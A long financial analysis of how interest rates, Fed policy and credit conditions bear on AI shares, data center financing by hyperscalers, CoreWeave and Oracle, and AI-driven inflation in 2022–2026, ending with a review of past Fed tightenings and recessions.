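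Interest rates hurt technology shares much more obviously in 2022. The Fed raised its policy rate from almost zero to a range of 4.25% to 4.50% that year, and the ten-year Treasury yield climbed from 1.5% to 3.9%. The S&P 500 lost 19%, the Nasdaq Composite 33% and the SOX 36%, and Nvidia's shares fell by half.

The increase in yields was large enough to cause losses of that size. If a company grows steadily at 3% a year and has a discount rate of 8%, a permanent rise of 2.4 percentage points in that rate would lower its share price by about 32%. Ten-year real yields rose even more than ordinary ones, from about −1% to 1.6%, so most of the increase did not come from higher expected inflation. But chipmakers also had other problems in 2022, because people who had bought computers during the pandemic didn't need new ones, and in October the US government restricted exports of advanced chips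 to China.

In 2023 the relationship seemed to break down. The Fed kept raising its rate that year, and the rate stayed above 5% from May 2023 until September 2024. But the Nasdaq gained 43% in 2023 and another 29% in 2024, and the SOX rose 65% and 19% in the same two years. Nvidia's shares more than tripled in 2023 and more than doubled in 2024.

This record is good evidence that AI shares can do well when rates are high. It is weaker evidence of what happens when rates rise, because the ten-year yield began and ended 2023 at 3.9%. Investors had already adjusted to higher rates in 2022, when share prices fell, and they didn't need to adjust again for another year at 3.9%.

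Between 19 July and 26 October 2023, the ten-year yield rose by about 1.1 percentage points and the Nasdaq fell 12%. The index therefore fell roughly 11% for each percentage point rise in the yield.

| Period | Rise in the ten-year yield | Fall in the Nasdaq Composite | Fall per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2.4 points | 33% | 14% |
| 19 July to 26 October 2023 | 1.1 points | 12% | 11% |
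| 5 June 2026 | 0.055 points | 4.2% | 76% |

The first two figures are similar and plausible as durations. The third is more than five times as large as either. Single-day price moves are always noisier than moves over months, but yields could explain the whole fall only if technology shares had become extraordinarily sensitive to interest rates since 2023.

Profits made the biggest difference after 2022. Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $61 billion the next year and $131 billion the year after. When revenue more than doubles in a year, a discount rate one or two points higher can't stop the shares from rising, as long as investors expect most of the new business to last. In 2022, when rates did so much harm, Nvidia's sales had stopped growing.

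## Would higher borrowing costs slow the building of data centers?

A one-percentage-point rise in interest rates would probably do little to stop Amazon or Microsoft from building data centers. It would do more harm to companies that borrow most of what they spend, such as CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips. By August 2026, lenders' caution about AI was probably costing Oracle more than several Fed rate rises would have. If building slowed, Nvidia and Micron would earn less, and their shares could fall even if investors valued distant profits as before.

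### How companies pay for data centers

In 2024 the largest builders hardly needed to borrow. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle spent $241 billion on capital expenditure that year and sold only $20 billion of bonds. The fund manager Vanguard compiled the figures below, which appear in Chief Investment Officer's *By the Numbers*.

| Year | Capex of the five companies | Bonds they sold | Bonds as a share of capex |
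|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $97 billion | $50 billion | 52% |
| 2021 | $131 billion | $42 billion | 32% |
| 2022 | $159 billion | $48 billion | 30% |
| 2023 | $154 billion | $17 billion | 11% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $20 billion | 8% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $93 billion | 22% |
| 2026 | $777 billion (forecast) | $132 billion (to 31 July) | 17% by July |

In 2020 the companies sold bonds worth half their capex, probably because interest rates close to zero made borrowing cheap. In 2026 they borrowed despite much higher rates because their spending was outgrowing their cash. CFi.CN's *科技巨头万亿发债推AI基建 信用市场风险与机遇并存* (2026) gave a forecast that the big cloud companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, would fall to minus $200 billion in 2027 before recovering.

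The same article put bond sales in 2026 at about $63 billion for Amazon, $45 billion for Alphabet and $25 billion each for Meta and Oracle. *Hyperscaler bond yields climb while Nvidia default insurance hits record* (Mark, 2026) reported a higher total of $194 billion for those four companies by early July. In November the Bank of England expected hyperscalers to sell more than $305 billion of bonds in the full year, which would be about 39% of the capex forecast in the table. Some of that money replaces old bonds, so the percentage overstates the share of building that bond sales pay for.

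Besides selling bonds, companies also use private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks or the bond market. The Swiss bank UBS estimated in 2025 that at least $50 billion of private credit had gone into AI in each of the previous three quarters, two to three times as much as public credit markets were providing.

Leases are harder to track. Typically, a separate company called a special purpose vehicle borrows to build a data center, and a hyperscaler signs a long lease on it. The debt belongs to the vehicle and may not appear among the hyperscaler's own, but the hyperscaler has promised years of rent and has sometimes guaranteed part of the loan. Leasing doesn't protect the hyperscaler from higher borrowing costs, because if interest rates rise before the parties agree on a lease, the builder will try to charge more rent.

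Companies can also sell new shares, as Alphabet did in June. Muhammad Qubbaj of Goldman Sachs welcomed such sales because they reduce a company's debt relative to its capital, leaving it room to borrow more later.

Forecasters had expected technology companies to rely more on outside funding. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that hyperscalers would spend about $3 trillion on data centers and other infrastructure through 2028 and could cover about half of it from cash flow. That December, according to Newswav, the Bank of England reported that large technology companies would probably fund about half of their AI spending from outside sources, mostly with debt.

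### Why Powell thought interest rates mattered little

At a press conference on 29 October 2025, Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, said he didn't think data center spending was "especially interest-sensitive" (EconomicGreenfield, 2025). The Fed had just cut its policy rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Chris Rugaber of the Associated Press had asked Powell whether the AI investment boom meant that rates weren't very restrictive, and whether more cuts might feed excessive investment or a bubble.

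Powell gave two main reasons why a small change in interest rates wouldn't slow the building of data centers (Ma, 2025, *Powell suggested tech giants fueling the AI boom and GDP hardly care*). The first was that companies were building because they expected AI to raise productivity over many years, and a small change in rates wouldn't alter that judgment. "It's not about 25 basis points here or there," he said. The second was that they were already making money from the work, whereas many companies in the dot-com bubble had no real earnings.

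Results published that evening supported him. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft had together spent $78 billion on capex in three months, 89% more than a year earlier. Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, said she had expected the company's capacity to catch up with demand but that it hadn't. A company that is turning customers away loses revenue every month a data center is delayed, so it is unlikely to postpone one to save a quarter of a percentage point in interest.

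According to Vanguard's figures, the five companies increased their capex by 56% in 2024, although the policy rate was above 5% for most of that year. This is good evidence that high rates don't deter companies that can pay in cash. It is weaker evidence for 2026, because the companies borrowed very little in 2023 and 2024.

Cash is only part of the case for Powell's view, because higher rates also make data centers more costly for companies that spend their own money. A company that spends $10 billion gives up the interest it could have earned on government bonds. Rates have little influence on the decision to build mainly because the possible gains and losses from AI are much larger than the interest.

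### A data center that costs $10 billion

Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion and borrows $7 billion of it. Each extra percentage point of interest would cost the company $70 million a year. If $6 billion of the building cost is for chips that last five years, the chips would lose $1.2 billion of value a year, about 17 times as much.

Suppose the company borrows at 6%, the buildings and power equipment last 20 years, and customers pay $2.5 billion a year for the computing power.

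| Yearly revenue and costs | Amount |
|---|---|
| Revenue | $2,500 million |
| Loss of value of the chips | −$1,200 million |
| Loss of value of buildings and equipment | −$200 million |
| Electricity and staff | −$300 million |
| Interest on $7 billion at 6% | −$420 million |
| Profit before tax | $380 million |

A quarter-point rise in the interest rate would cost $17.5 million a year and leave the project almost as attractive as before. If customers paid 10% less, profit would fall by $250 million. If the chips lasted four years instead of five, it would fall by $300 million. The interest rate would have to rise by more than four percentage points to reduce profit as much as the shorter chip life would.

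But the owners put in only $3 billion of their own money, and they bear the whole increase in interest. They earn 12.7% a year on that money when the interest rate is 6%, and 10.3% when it is 7%. A one-point increase in the rate therefore raises total costs by only 3% but cuts profit by 18%. A project that was already barely profitable might not go ahead.

The hyperscalers as a group are much less exposed because they borrow a smaller share of what they spend. Goldman Sachs expected them to sell $420 billion of debt in 2027, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026). An extra percentage point of interest on all of that debt would cost them $4.2 billion a year. Analysts expected the five companies in Vanguard's table to spend $1.08 trillion on capex that year, so the extra interest would equal about 0.4% of that spending.

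The big cloud companies' earnings have grown almost as much as their debts. CFi.CN reported that their debt had risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while their annual earnings before interest, tax and depreciation had risen by $323 billion.

### CoreWeave and Oracle

CoreWeave is closer to the owner in the example than to Amazon. In the third quarter of 2026, its revenue rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion, but it lost $709 million. Its net interest expense was $846 million, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). Without that expense, it would have made a profit of about $137 million.

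CoreWeave's interest expense was about 23% of its revenue. The share was about the same a year earlier, when its quarterly interest expense was $311 million (Fortune, 2025). The company's rapid growth hasn't made its debt easier to carry so far, because it keeps borrowing to grow.

The company planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026 and expected revenue of about $13 billion. Even if it had no other costs, it would need about $25 billion in outside funding. If it borrowed that amount, each extra percentage point of interest would add $250 million a year to its interest bill, a large sum for a company that earned $137 million before interest in its latest quarter.

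Strong demand partly protects CoreWeave from higher borrowing costs. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, said in August that prices for access to Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and that older chips were renting at prices last seen years before, Fortune (2026) reported. Customers had also signed contracts for about $132.5 billion of future business by the autumn. If its interest costs rise, the company can charge more in new contracts, but it can't easily raise prices that existing contracts fix.

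In November CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and ruled out new unsecured debt for now. Unsecured lenders have no claim on particular assets if the borrower fails, so they usually demand more interest than lenders who can seize chips or other equipment. An analyst quoted in *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now* (Dina, 2026) called CoreWeave "a structurally challenged business". The company can still borrow against its chips and contracts or sell shares, but it has fewer ways to pay for its plans than a hyperscaler.

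Oracle is larger and more established than CoreWeave, but investors still demanded a high interest rate to lend to it. Mark reported that its long-term bonds yielded nearly 7.8% at the start of August. A 30-year Treasury bond probably yielded about 5.25% then, since the yield had been near 5% in mid-June and Treasury yields had risen by 25 to 30 basis points by the end of July. Oracle was therefore paying roughly 2.5 percentage points more than the government. CFi.CN put the average difference for highly rated US companies at about 0.75 points in November.

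Interest rates will also matter more as old loans come due. A company that borrowed $7 billion for five years at a fixed 6% pays no extra interest when rates rise until it has to repay the loan. If it then has to refinance the whole amount at 8%, its interest bill rises by $140 million a year. By then the original chips are worn out or outdated, so the new lender has less to seize if the company fails and may lend less. The company must then raise the rest elsewhere or sell assets.

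### The Fed's rate and the credit spread

About 5.25 points of Oracle's 7.8% yield came from the yield on government debt, which depends on what investors expect the Fed to do and on the term premium. The remaining 2.5 points were Oracle's credit spread, the extra yield that lenders demand because the company might default or because they already own a lot of its debt.

The Fed influences the cost of floating-rate loans much more than that of long-term fixed-rate bonds. Many bank and private loans have a floating rate, which moves with short-term interest rates. If the $7 billion in the example were a floating-rate loan, a quarter-point Fed rise would cost the data center an extra $17.5 million a year almost at once. A ten-year bond has a fixed rate. If investors expected the Fed to reverse the rise after two years, the average policy rate they expected over the decade would increase by only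 0.05 percentage points, and a new $7 billion bond would cost $3.5 million more a year.

A change in the spread over government borrowing costs affects every new loan in full. Oracle's spread was roughly 1.75 points wider than that of the average highly rated company, equal to seven quarter-point Fed rises. Differences in maturity explain some of the gap, because spreads are usually wider on long bonds than on short ones. Even so, it is hard to attribute most of Oracle's spread to the Fed, which hadn't raised its rate by then.

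The two parts are partly connected. A Fed that seems determined to raise rates can make investors more nervous, as Bernanke and Kuttner found for shares, and nervous lenders demand wider spreads. Higher rates also slow the economy, which makes defaults more likely. But Qubbaj described an opposite effect. Some investors buy bonds whenever the total yield is high enough, and their demand helps keep spreads narrow when government yields are high. In June these investors were putting a lot of money into bond funds.

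### Lenders from June to November

Qubbaj said on 11 June that he saw little danger in the credit market. Credit spreads were at their narrowest of the current cycle. The term premium had risen, but investors weren't asking for more compensation for default risk. He argued that the credit cycle, the repeated swing from easy lending to tight lending, had only just begun, because the economy had far less debt relative to its capital than before the 2008 financial crisis.

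He expected strain in 12 to 18 months. By then the companies would have borrowed much more, and the Treasury would probably be selling more long-term debt, so both the term premium and spreads could rise. He would watch for borrowers having to offer concessions, meaning a higher yield on new bonds than on similar ones already in the market, and for some investors no longer buying.

Concessions came much sooner than that, about two months after Qubbaj's interview. Alphabet, one of the industry's safest borrowers, had to offer a large one to complete a bond sale in August, BNN Bloomberg reported, citing the bank BNY. Buyers still bought the bonds, so only half of Qubbaj's test had been met.

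The minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting recorded that hyperscalers' spreads had widened further compared with those of other highly rated companies. Corporate bond spreads as a whole had barely changed and were still very low by historical standards. A general credit squeeze caused by the Fed should have widened spreads for other companies too, so lenders were worried about AI borrowers in particular.

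The July minutes contained worse news about private credit. Business development companies, funds that lend mainly to small and medium-sized businesses, received more withdrawal requests from investors in the second quarter. Paying investors back leaves a fund with less to lend. A few Fed officials noted that AI companies were relying more on borrowing, including from regional banks and nonbank lenders. But defaults on private loans had hardly changed, and banks had eased their lending standards for the fourth quarter in a row.

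By September, bond buyers were competing for new bonds from insurers and drug companies but asking AI companies for generous terms. Portfolio managers told Reuters that they were worried about how much more debt was coming and how little they could tell about the return on it, not about hyperscalers defaulting. Colby Stilson of the investment firm Brown Advisory said that his team had become "very selective" about hyperscaler debt for these reasons.

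Some funds were also reconsidering how much debt they should hold from any one borrower. If a fund may put no more than 3% of its money into one company's bonds and has reached that limit, it can't buy more, even at a higher yield. Lenders may also refuse a risky borrower rather than charge more, because a higher interest bill would itself make default more likely. Being refused would hurt a company like CoreWeave, which has to raise money continually, more than paying an extra percentage point of interest.

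In August, Nvidia announced a plan to mobilize $500 billion for AI infrastructure with four large investment firms: Apollo, Blackstone, BlackRock and Brookfield. The money could keep construction going if bond buyers held back, but it would also tie Nvidia more closely to its customers' finances. If demand for computing power fell, Nvidia could lose sales just as the loans went bad.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 26 November, warned that AI financing was becoming "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and that trouble in one part of the financial system was more likely to spread to others. The Bank estimated that hyperscalers' potential obligations were slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explained that this total includes leases, promised purchases, guarantees and backup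 credit as well as ordinary debt. The companies therefore don't pay interest on the full amount, and a rise in rates wouldn't affect all of it.

The Bank of England expected AI companies to need even more outside money in 2027 and to seek it from more kinds of lenders. It thought this financing could come under strain in a wider financial shock or if expectations for AI revenue fell, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Disappointing sales of AI services could therefore cut off credit for new data centers even if the Fed were lowering rates.

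## Does the AI build-out itself push up inflation and interest rates?

By the summer of 2026, the AI boom was probably adding about 0.4 percentage points to measured US core inflation, at least as much as tariffs were. Core inflation, which leaves out food and energy, was 3.3% in July, so AI accounted for about a third of the overshoot above the Fed's 2% target. The boom was one of the Fed's reasons to raise rates, although McGeever treated the Fed as an outside force that might stop it.

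### How data centers raise other prices

AI companies have been buying huge amounts of goods whose supply takes years to expand, most clearly memory chips. The columnist Jonathan Levin (2026) explained in *Warsh's AI optimism may box him in at the Fed* that the high-bandwidth memory AI companies want takes up factory capacity that would otherwise make ordinary memory for phones and laptops. Rugaber (2026) reported in *Massive AI buildout poses latest inflation threat* that JPMorgan Chase economists estimated some memory chips would cost up to 400% more at the end of 2026 than in 2024. In June, Apple raised its laptop and iPad prices by about 15% to 25%, with a top-end MacBook going from $1,699 to $1,999.

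The build-out also pushes up the prices of electricity and building materials. *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (Horwich, 2026), a Minneapolis Fed article, reports that steelmakers blamed data centers for their higher power bills, and that data center construction raised the price of steel.

Rising share prices also add to demand, because people who feel richer spend more. Alisdair McKay, an economist at the Minneapolis Fed, told Horwich that Americans spend about 3 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth. The S&P 500 had risen 80% since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and McKay estimated that the gains were adding between 0.5% and 1% of US output to consumer spending each year. A crash in AI shares would instead reduce spending and help the Fed curb inflation. If the $2 trillion loss of 5 June had lasted, it would have cut spending by about $60 billion a year, or roughly 0.2%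 of output.

So far, AI has changed what Americans invest in more than how much they invest. McKay pointed out that annual spending by the five biggest AI builders was heading for nearly $1 trillion, compared with total private investment of about $5.5 trillion. But private investment has stayed roughly flat as a share of the economy since 2018, mainly because home building has shrunk. High interest rates discourage home building, and data centers compete with it for materials and money.

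If Powell was right that a small rate rise hardly affects the largest data center builders, the Fed can offset their demand only by restraining borrowers who do respond, such as home buyers. It may also have to raise rates further than if the builders responded themselves. The hyperscalers' spending could then push up interest costs for CoreWeave, which is much less able to bear them.

### What Fed officials said in June

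The minutes of the June 2026 meeting mention AI more than 20 times, by Horwich's count, compared with once in the June 2025 minutes. The minutes use words such as "some" and "many" instead of giving the number of officials who held a view. In one passage, "many" officials favored a year-end rate within or slightly below the current range, and "many other" officials favored a higher one. The dot plot showed nine in each group, so "many" meant about half of the 19 officials, and "most" presumably meant more than that.

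| View recorded in the Federal Reserve's June minutes | Officials |
|---|---|
| Growth above the economy's sustainable pace, partly due to AI investment, could make inflation more persistent | Most |
| Stock market gains and tax refunds had supported consumer spending, especially among richer households | Most |
| Demand for AI infrastructure would probably keep pushing up the prices of technology products and electricity | Many |
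| AI would eventually lower costs and inflation, but this would probably take time | Some |

More officials worried about the whole economy overheating than about higher laptop prices. Overheating is the more serious problem for a central bank because it can spread to wages and services. But Fed staff expected the economy to grow at about its sustainable pace in 2026, and many officials didn't see the labor market as a source of inflation.

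Opinion at the Fed was changing quickly. On 4 June, the day before the crash, Mary Daly of the San Francisco Fed said she didn't think AI was behind the rise in inflation, which she blamed on tariffs, energy and food (Reuters' *Fed's Daly says AI is not for now driving inflation* (2026)). Two months later, her *Economic Shocks and Monetary Policy* (Daly, 2026) listed AI, tariffs and energy as three shocks that had raised inflation.

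Officials also disagreed about whether to respond to the price rises or wait for them to pass. McKay thought AI's effect could last longer than a tariff's or a war's because companies might keep building data centers for years. John Williams, president of the New York Fed, said the Fed shouldn't ignore AI demand if it kept pushing up inflation, Wallstreetcn reported in July.

### The size of the effect

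The estimate of 0.4 points comes from two Minneapolis Fed economists, Mehrotra and Waugh (2026), in *Initially delayed, the pass-through of tariffs to consumer prices has arrived*. They looked at video and information processing equipment, which faces few tariffs and makes up 2.4% of core consumer spending. Its prices rose 12.2% in the year to July, compared with a fall of 6.5% a year from 2015 to 2019. Multiplying that 18.7-point difference by the 2.4% share gives about 0.45 points. More than a third of the effect comes from prices no longer falling, so the estimate depends on the assumption that, without AI, this equipment would have kept getting cheaper as fast as it did before the pandemic.

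By the same economists' calculation, tariffs contributed between 0.2 and 0.4 points. Even without either influence, core inflation would have been at least 2.5%.

Other estimates are of a similar size. Megan Peters of Goldman Sachs put AI's contribution at just over 0.2 points in July and expected it to reach 0.5 by the end of the year. By October the bank's figure was 0.45, according to the Chinese site JRJ's summary of a MarketWatch report. TD Economics, part of a Canadian bank, gave a much higher estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 points so far in 2026. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) found an effect of about 0.2 points a year from 2007 to 2025, which had been growing.

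Electricity is a small part of the AI build-out's effect on inflation. *Data Center Boom Expected to Raise Electricity Component of PCE Inflation* (Kay, Kilian and Taylor, 2026) estimated that data centers would add between 0.04 and 0.13 percentage points to overall inflation in 2030 by raising electricity prices.

Some of the measured effect may not be real. Goldman attributed about 0.2 of its 0.45 points to software and accessories, and thought most of this was measurement error. According to the Reuters columnist Mike Dolan, the official software category included blank storage such as flash drives, whose price jumped 70% during a surge in the category between November and March. The government's statisticians planned to remove storage from the category from the August figures. KPMG (2026) expected the September update of their methods to lower measured annual inflation by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

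The effect could also fade quickly, because inflation measures how fast prices rise, not how high they are. If a memory chip goes from $10 to $50 and stays there, it adds to inflation for a year and then stops. Goldman expected AI's contribution to fall to 0.1 percentage points by the end of 2027. New memory factories should open in 2027 and 2028, according to Levin.

A rule of thumb from the economist John Taylor says that a central bank should raise its policy rate by 1.5 percentage points for each extra point of inflation. An extra 0.4 points of inflation would then call for a rate roughly 0.6 points higher, or between two and three quarter-point rises. If the Fed expected the effect to pass, it would raise rates less, perhaps not at all.

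### Warsh's case that AI will lower inflation

Kevin Warsh thought AI would eventually lower inflation by making the economy more productive. In a *Wall Street Journal* column in November 2025, shortly before Trump picked him to lead the Fed, he called AI "a significant disinflationary force."

AI could ease inflation by slowing the growth of labor costs. American workers' hourly pay rose 3.4% in the year to May 2026. If they produced 1.5% more per hour, the labor cost of each product rose by about 1.9%, which fits the Fed's inflation target. If AI raised productivity growth to 2.5%, that cost would rise by only 0.9%. Companies could then give the same pay rises with smaller price increases, and the economy could grow faster before the Fed had to restrain it.

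The 1990s are the usual precedent. In 1996 Alan Greenspan, then the Fed chair, suspected that computers were making workers more productive than official figures showed, and he resisted colleagues who wanted higher rates. Unemployment kept falling for several years while inflation stayed moderate.

Anna Paulson, president of the Philadelphia Fed, thought the Fed had less room to take that gamble in 2026 because inflation was already above target. In March she said that any big productivity gains probably lay ahead and that she would give more weight to the danger of overheating (Bloomberg Government's *Fed's Paulson Says Productivity Gains From AI Still to Be Seen* (2026)). A company has to buy the chips and build the data center before anyone can use them to save labor. McKay told Horwich that the economy was still "building the machine," and that AI's early productivity gains wouldn't make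 data centers easier to build.

Evidence on productivity was mixed. Horwich found no sign of a boom in three broad measures, one of which, adjusted for how intensively companies use their workers and machines, had been declining since 2024. But in September, Li (2026) wrote in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, for the San Francisco Fed, that a pickup in labor productivity was driving US growth. Labor productivity is output per hour, so it can rise for reasons other than AI, such as people having more equipment or working harder.

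Even large savings might not reach consumers. The asset manager State Street noted that companies could keep them as profit, which would disappoint Warsh but please shareholders.

Warsh became more cautious about the short run once he was in office. In mid-July he said AI would probably raise measured prices over the next year but that this needn't be inflationary, according to AInauten's *Warsh*, a news summary. Inflation in this sense means a continuing rise in all prices rather than a one-time jump in some. In August he said that inflation wasn't cooling enough across the broader categories. By the time he spoke in Bangkok on 16 October, the Fed had raised its rate by a quarter of a point. He said AI was "obviously hitting the demand side of the economy" before the supply side, Almazora (2026) reported in *Warsh touts US economic resilience, keeps coy on next rate move*. He still expected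 AI to make countries more productive but warned that the path would be "very bumpy."

By then Warsh had accepted the main objection to his thesis, at least on timing. Levin called the thesis a long-run bet and worried instead that Warsh might overreact if the AI boom stalled, giving up on further rate rises while inflation was still too high. He saw a benefit in a slowdown, since AI companies would leave more memory for everyone else. The September rise is some evidence against Levin's fear, because Warsh tightened despite his optimism about AI. But AI companies' funding problems worsened in October, and a rate decision during a slump would be a harder test.

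### Faster growth and the neutral rate

If Warsh is right about productivity, inflation could fall without interest rates falling much. When people expect faster growth, they save less and companies borrow more, which tends to raise the neutral rate, the interest rate that neither stimulates nor slows the economy.

A higher neutral rate would make Fed policy looser even if the Fed left its policy rate unchanged. If the neutral rate is 3%, a policy rate of 3.6% slows the economy. If the AI boom lifts the neutral rate to 3.6%, the same policy rate no longer slows the economy, and the Fed has to raise it to keep the same restraint. While he was still chair, Powell said the build-out was probably raising the neutral rate in the near term, according to AllMind AI's *Jerome Powell says you're right to blame data centers*. Cristina Arellano of the Minneapolis Fed agreed that AI was pushing the neutral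 rate up but expected a limited effect, because technology makes up about 15% of US output and only 7% of consumption.

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) applies this logic to the extreme case of transformative AI, which it defines as AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or wipes out humanity. Either prospect should raise real interest rates today, because people have little reason to save if they expect to be much richer soon or to die.

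Their starting point is a standard formula:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, g is consumption growth, and ρ measures how much people prefer having money now, which rises with the risk of extinction. σ measures how willing people are to shift spending between years. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, and growth of 30% gives 31%.

Chow and colleagues tested the link between growth and interest rates with inflation-linked bonds and with professional forecasts covering 89 countries. When forecasters raised their expectations of long-run growth by one percentage point, real rates rose by about half a point on average, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to one point across the tests. But changes in expected growth explained at most about a tenth of the changes in rates.

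In March 2026, Halperin said the 30-year US real rate was 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but still within its historical range (Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026)). He concluded that investors weren't confidently expecting explosive growth soon, but he didn't think rates could rule out milder growth, such as 5% a year. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first presented the argument, they also allowed that investors might be wrong about how soon AI would arrive.

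Several objections concern the theory itself. AI might make the future more uncertain, leading people to save more as a precaution. It might create products so attractive that even rich people still want more money to spend. The gains might also go to only a few people. The answer depends heavily on a model's assumptions. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) reports a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In an earlier model by Maresca (2025), however, expectations of such AI could push rates up well before it arrived.

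Bond prices also don't fit the simple story that AI pushes up interest rates. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) studied 30 major AI model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term Treasury yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The declines were concentrated around releases after which forecasters expected human-level AI sooner.

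If investors had taken these models as a sign of faster growth for everyone, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi offered several explanations, including weaker expected growth in consumption, a lower perceived chance of an extreme outcome, and more saving by wealthy people whose shares had gained. Their data couldn't show which was right. Thirty releases is also a small sample, and yields began to fall before the models came out. Still, the result makes it unlikely that hopes of explosive growth from AI caused the rise in yields in the spring of 2026. Oil, solid hiring and spending on data centers are more likely causes.

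### What the cause of a rate rise means for AI shares

Share prices depend on the gap between the discount rate and the growth of profits, so it matters why rates go up. The oil shock that followed the outbreak of war with Iran raised inflation without increasing demand for AI chips. If the Fed responds to such a shock by raising real rates, AI companies face a higher discount rate without faster profit growth to offset it.

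Faster growth raises both profits and interest rates. Shares gain if real rates rise by half a percentage point for each extra point of growth, in line with the average that Chow and colleagues found. Shares lose value only if rates rise by more than growth does. Economists disagree about how likely that is. Chow and colleagues considered the effect of transformative AI on shares too uncertain to predict because, for example, governments might seize the profits or companies not yet on the stock market might earn them.

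Interest rates rose in 2026, first because of higher oil prices and later because of strong economic data. Between the Fed's meetings in late April and mid-June, when the data mattered more than oil, the S&P 500 gained almost 6%, despite the crash of 5 June. The Fed's market staff attributed much of the gain to higher earnings forecasts.

When the AI build-out pushes up memory prices, Apple pays more and the Fed has another reason to tighten, but Micron and SK Hynix collect the higher prices as revenue. This partly protects them from a rate rise that the memory shortage helps to cause. Once the new factories open, cheaper memory would lower inflation and let the Fed ease policy, but it would also cut memory makers' profits, so their shares could fall even as interest rates fell.

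## Have Fed rate rises ended earlier expansions and stock booms?

The Fed probably helped end most of the US economic expansions that finished between 1957 and 1990. The evidence that its rate rises end stock booms is much weaker. Share prices kept climbing for just over eight months after its first rise in 1999, for 19 months after its first in 1928, and for more than three years after its first in 2004. In 1994 they stalled for a year and then rose by a third.

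### Dornbusch's sentence

McGeever borrowed the remark about the Fed from Rudi Dornbusch, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) best known for his work on exchange rates. In "How Real Is U.S. Prosperity?", a column MIT reprinted in December 1997, Dornbusch wrote that no American expansion in the previous four decades had "died in bed of old age" and that "every one was murdered by the Federal Reserve."

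The US economy had been growing since 1991. In *Beyond Shocks* (1998), Fuhrer and Schuh recalled that many commentators in the summer of 1997 were asking whether the business cycle was dead. Dornbusch's remark explained why an expansion might last. If expansions end only because of the Fed, a careful Fed can keep one going. In July 1998 he predicted in the *Wall Street Journal* that this one would run forever, but it ended in March 2001.

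Dornbusch wrote about expansions, periods when output and employment grow, but the columns of June 2026 applied his idea to share prices. Share prices often fall during expansions. The S&P 500 lost a third of its value between August and December 1987, yet the next recession didn't start for almost three years. Technology shares also fell steeply in 2022 without a recession.

### Old age

The evidence supports the first half of Dornbusch's sentence well. In *Will the Economic Recovery Die of Old Age?*, Rudebusch (2016) used the statistics of human lifetimes to study expansions. A 50-year-old American man has a 0.5% chance of dying within a year, and a 90-year-old has a 17% chance. Expansions since the Second World War, by contrast, have hardly become more likely to end as they went on. One that had lasted 50 months had about a 2% chance of ending in the next month, and one that had lasted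 80 months had practically the same chance.

Expansions between 1854 and 1938 became more likely to end as they grew older. Rudebusch didn't find this pattern after World War II, and he thought the main reason was that the government and the Fed had begun trying to steady the economy. His postwar sample contains only a dozen expansions, so he could have missed a mild effect of age. Even if age doesn't end expansions, many things besides the Fed could.

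### Eleven rounds of rate rises

Alan Blinder studied every major Fed tightening since 1965 in *Landings, Soft and Hard* (2023). He was the Fed's vice chairman in the mid-1990s, so he helped make some of the decisions he judged. The figures below come from a talk he gave in 2022 while working on the subject.

| Tightening | Rise in the policy rate | Recession began | Fall in output |
|---|---|---|---|
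| 1965–66 | 1.75 points | None | None |
| 1967–69 | 5.40 | January 1970 | 0.6% |
| 1972–74 | 9.60 | December 1973 | 2.7% |
| 1977–80 | 13.00 | February 1980 | 2.2% |
| 1980–81 | 10.00 | August 1981 | 2.1% |
| 1983–84 | 3.15 | None | None |
| 1988–89 | 3.25 | August 1990 | 1.4% |
| 1994–95 | 3.10 | None | None |
| 1999–2000 | 1.90 | April 2001 | 0.1% |
| 2004–06 | 4.25 | January 2008 | 3.8% |
| 2015–19 | 2.25 | March 2020 | 10.1% |

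Every recession in the table followed a tightening, but that is weak evidence that the Fed caused them, because it raises rates in almost every long expansion and so almost any recession will follow a tightening. A better test is how often a tightening was followed by a recession, which happened eight times out of 11. Blinder did not blame the Fed for three of those eight recessions. He blamed Iraq's invasion of Kuwait for the recession of 1990, doubted that rate rises caused the one that began in 2008, and thought it impossible to blame them for the pandemic recession.

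That leaves five recessions. Conversable Economist's *Hard and Soft Landings* (2023) would also exclude the 2001 recession, on the grounds that the collapse of the dot-com boom caused it. But the Fed may have helped to cause that collapse, so excluding the recession assumes that rate rises did not end the boom, which is the point in question.

Blinder concluded that the Fed does better than its reputation. He counted a landing as soft if output fell by less than 1%, or if no recession began for at least a year after the tightening. Brookings' *What is a soft landing?* reports that five of the 11 tightenings met this standard. The standard is generous for judging Dornbusch's claim, since the recessions of 1970 and 2001 ended long expansions even though output barely fell. The Cato Institute counted only four soft landings and eight hard ones over the whole postwar period.

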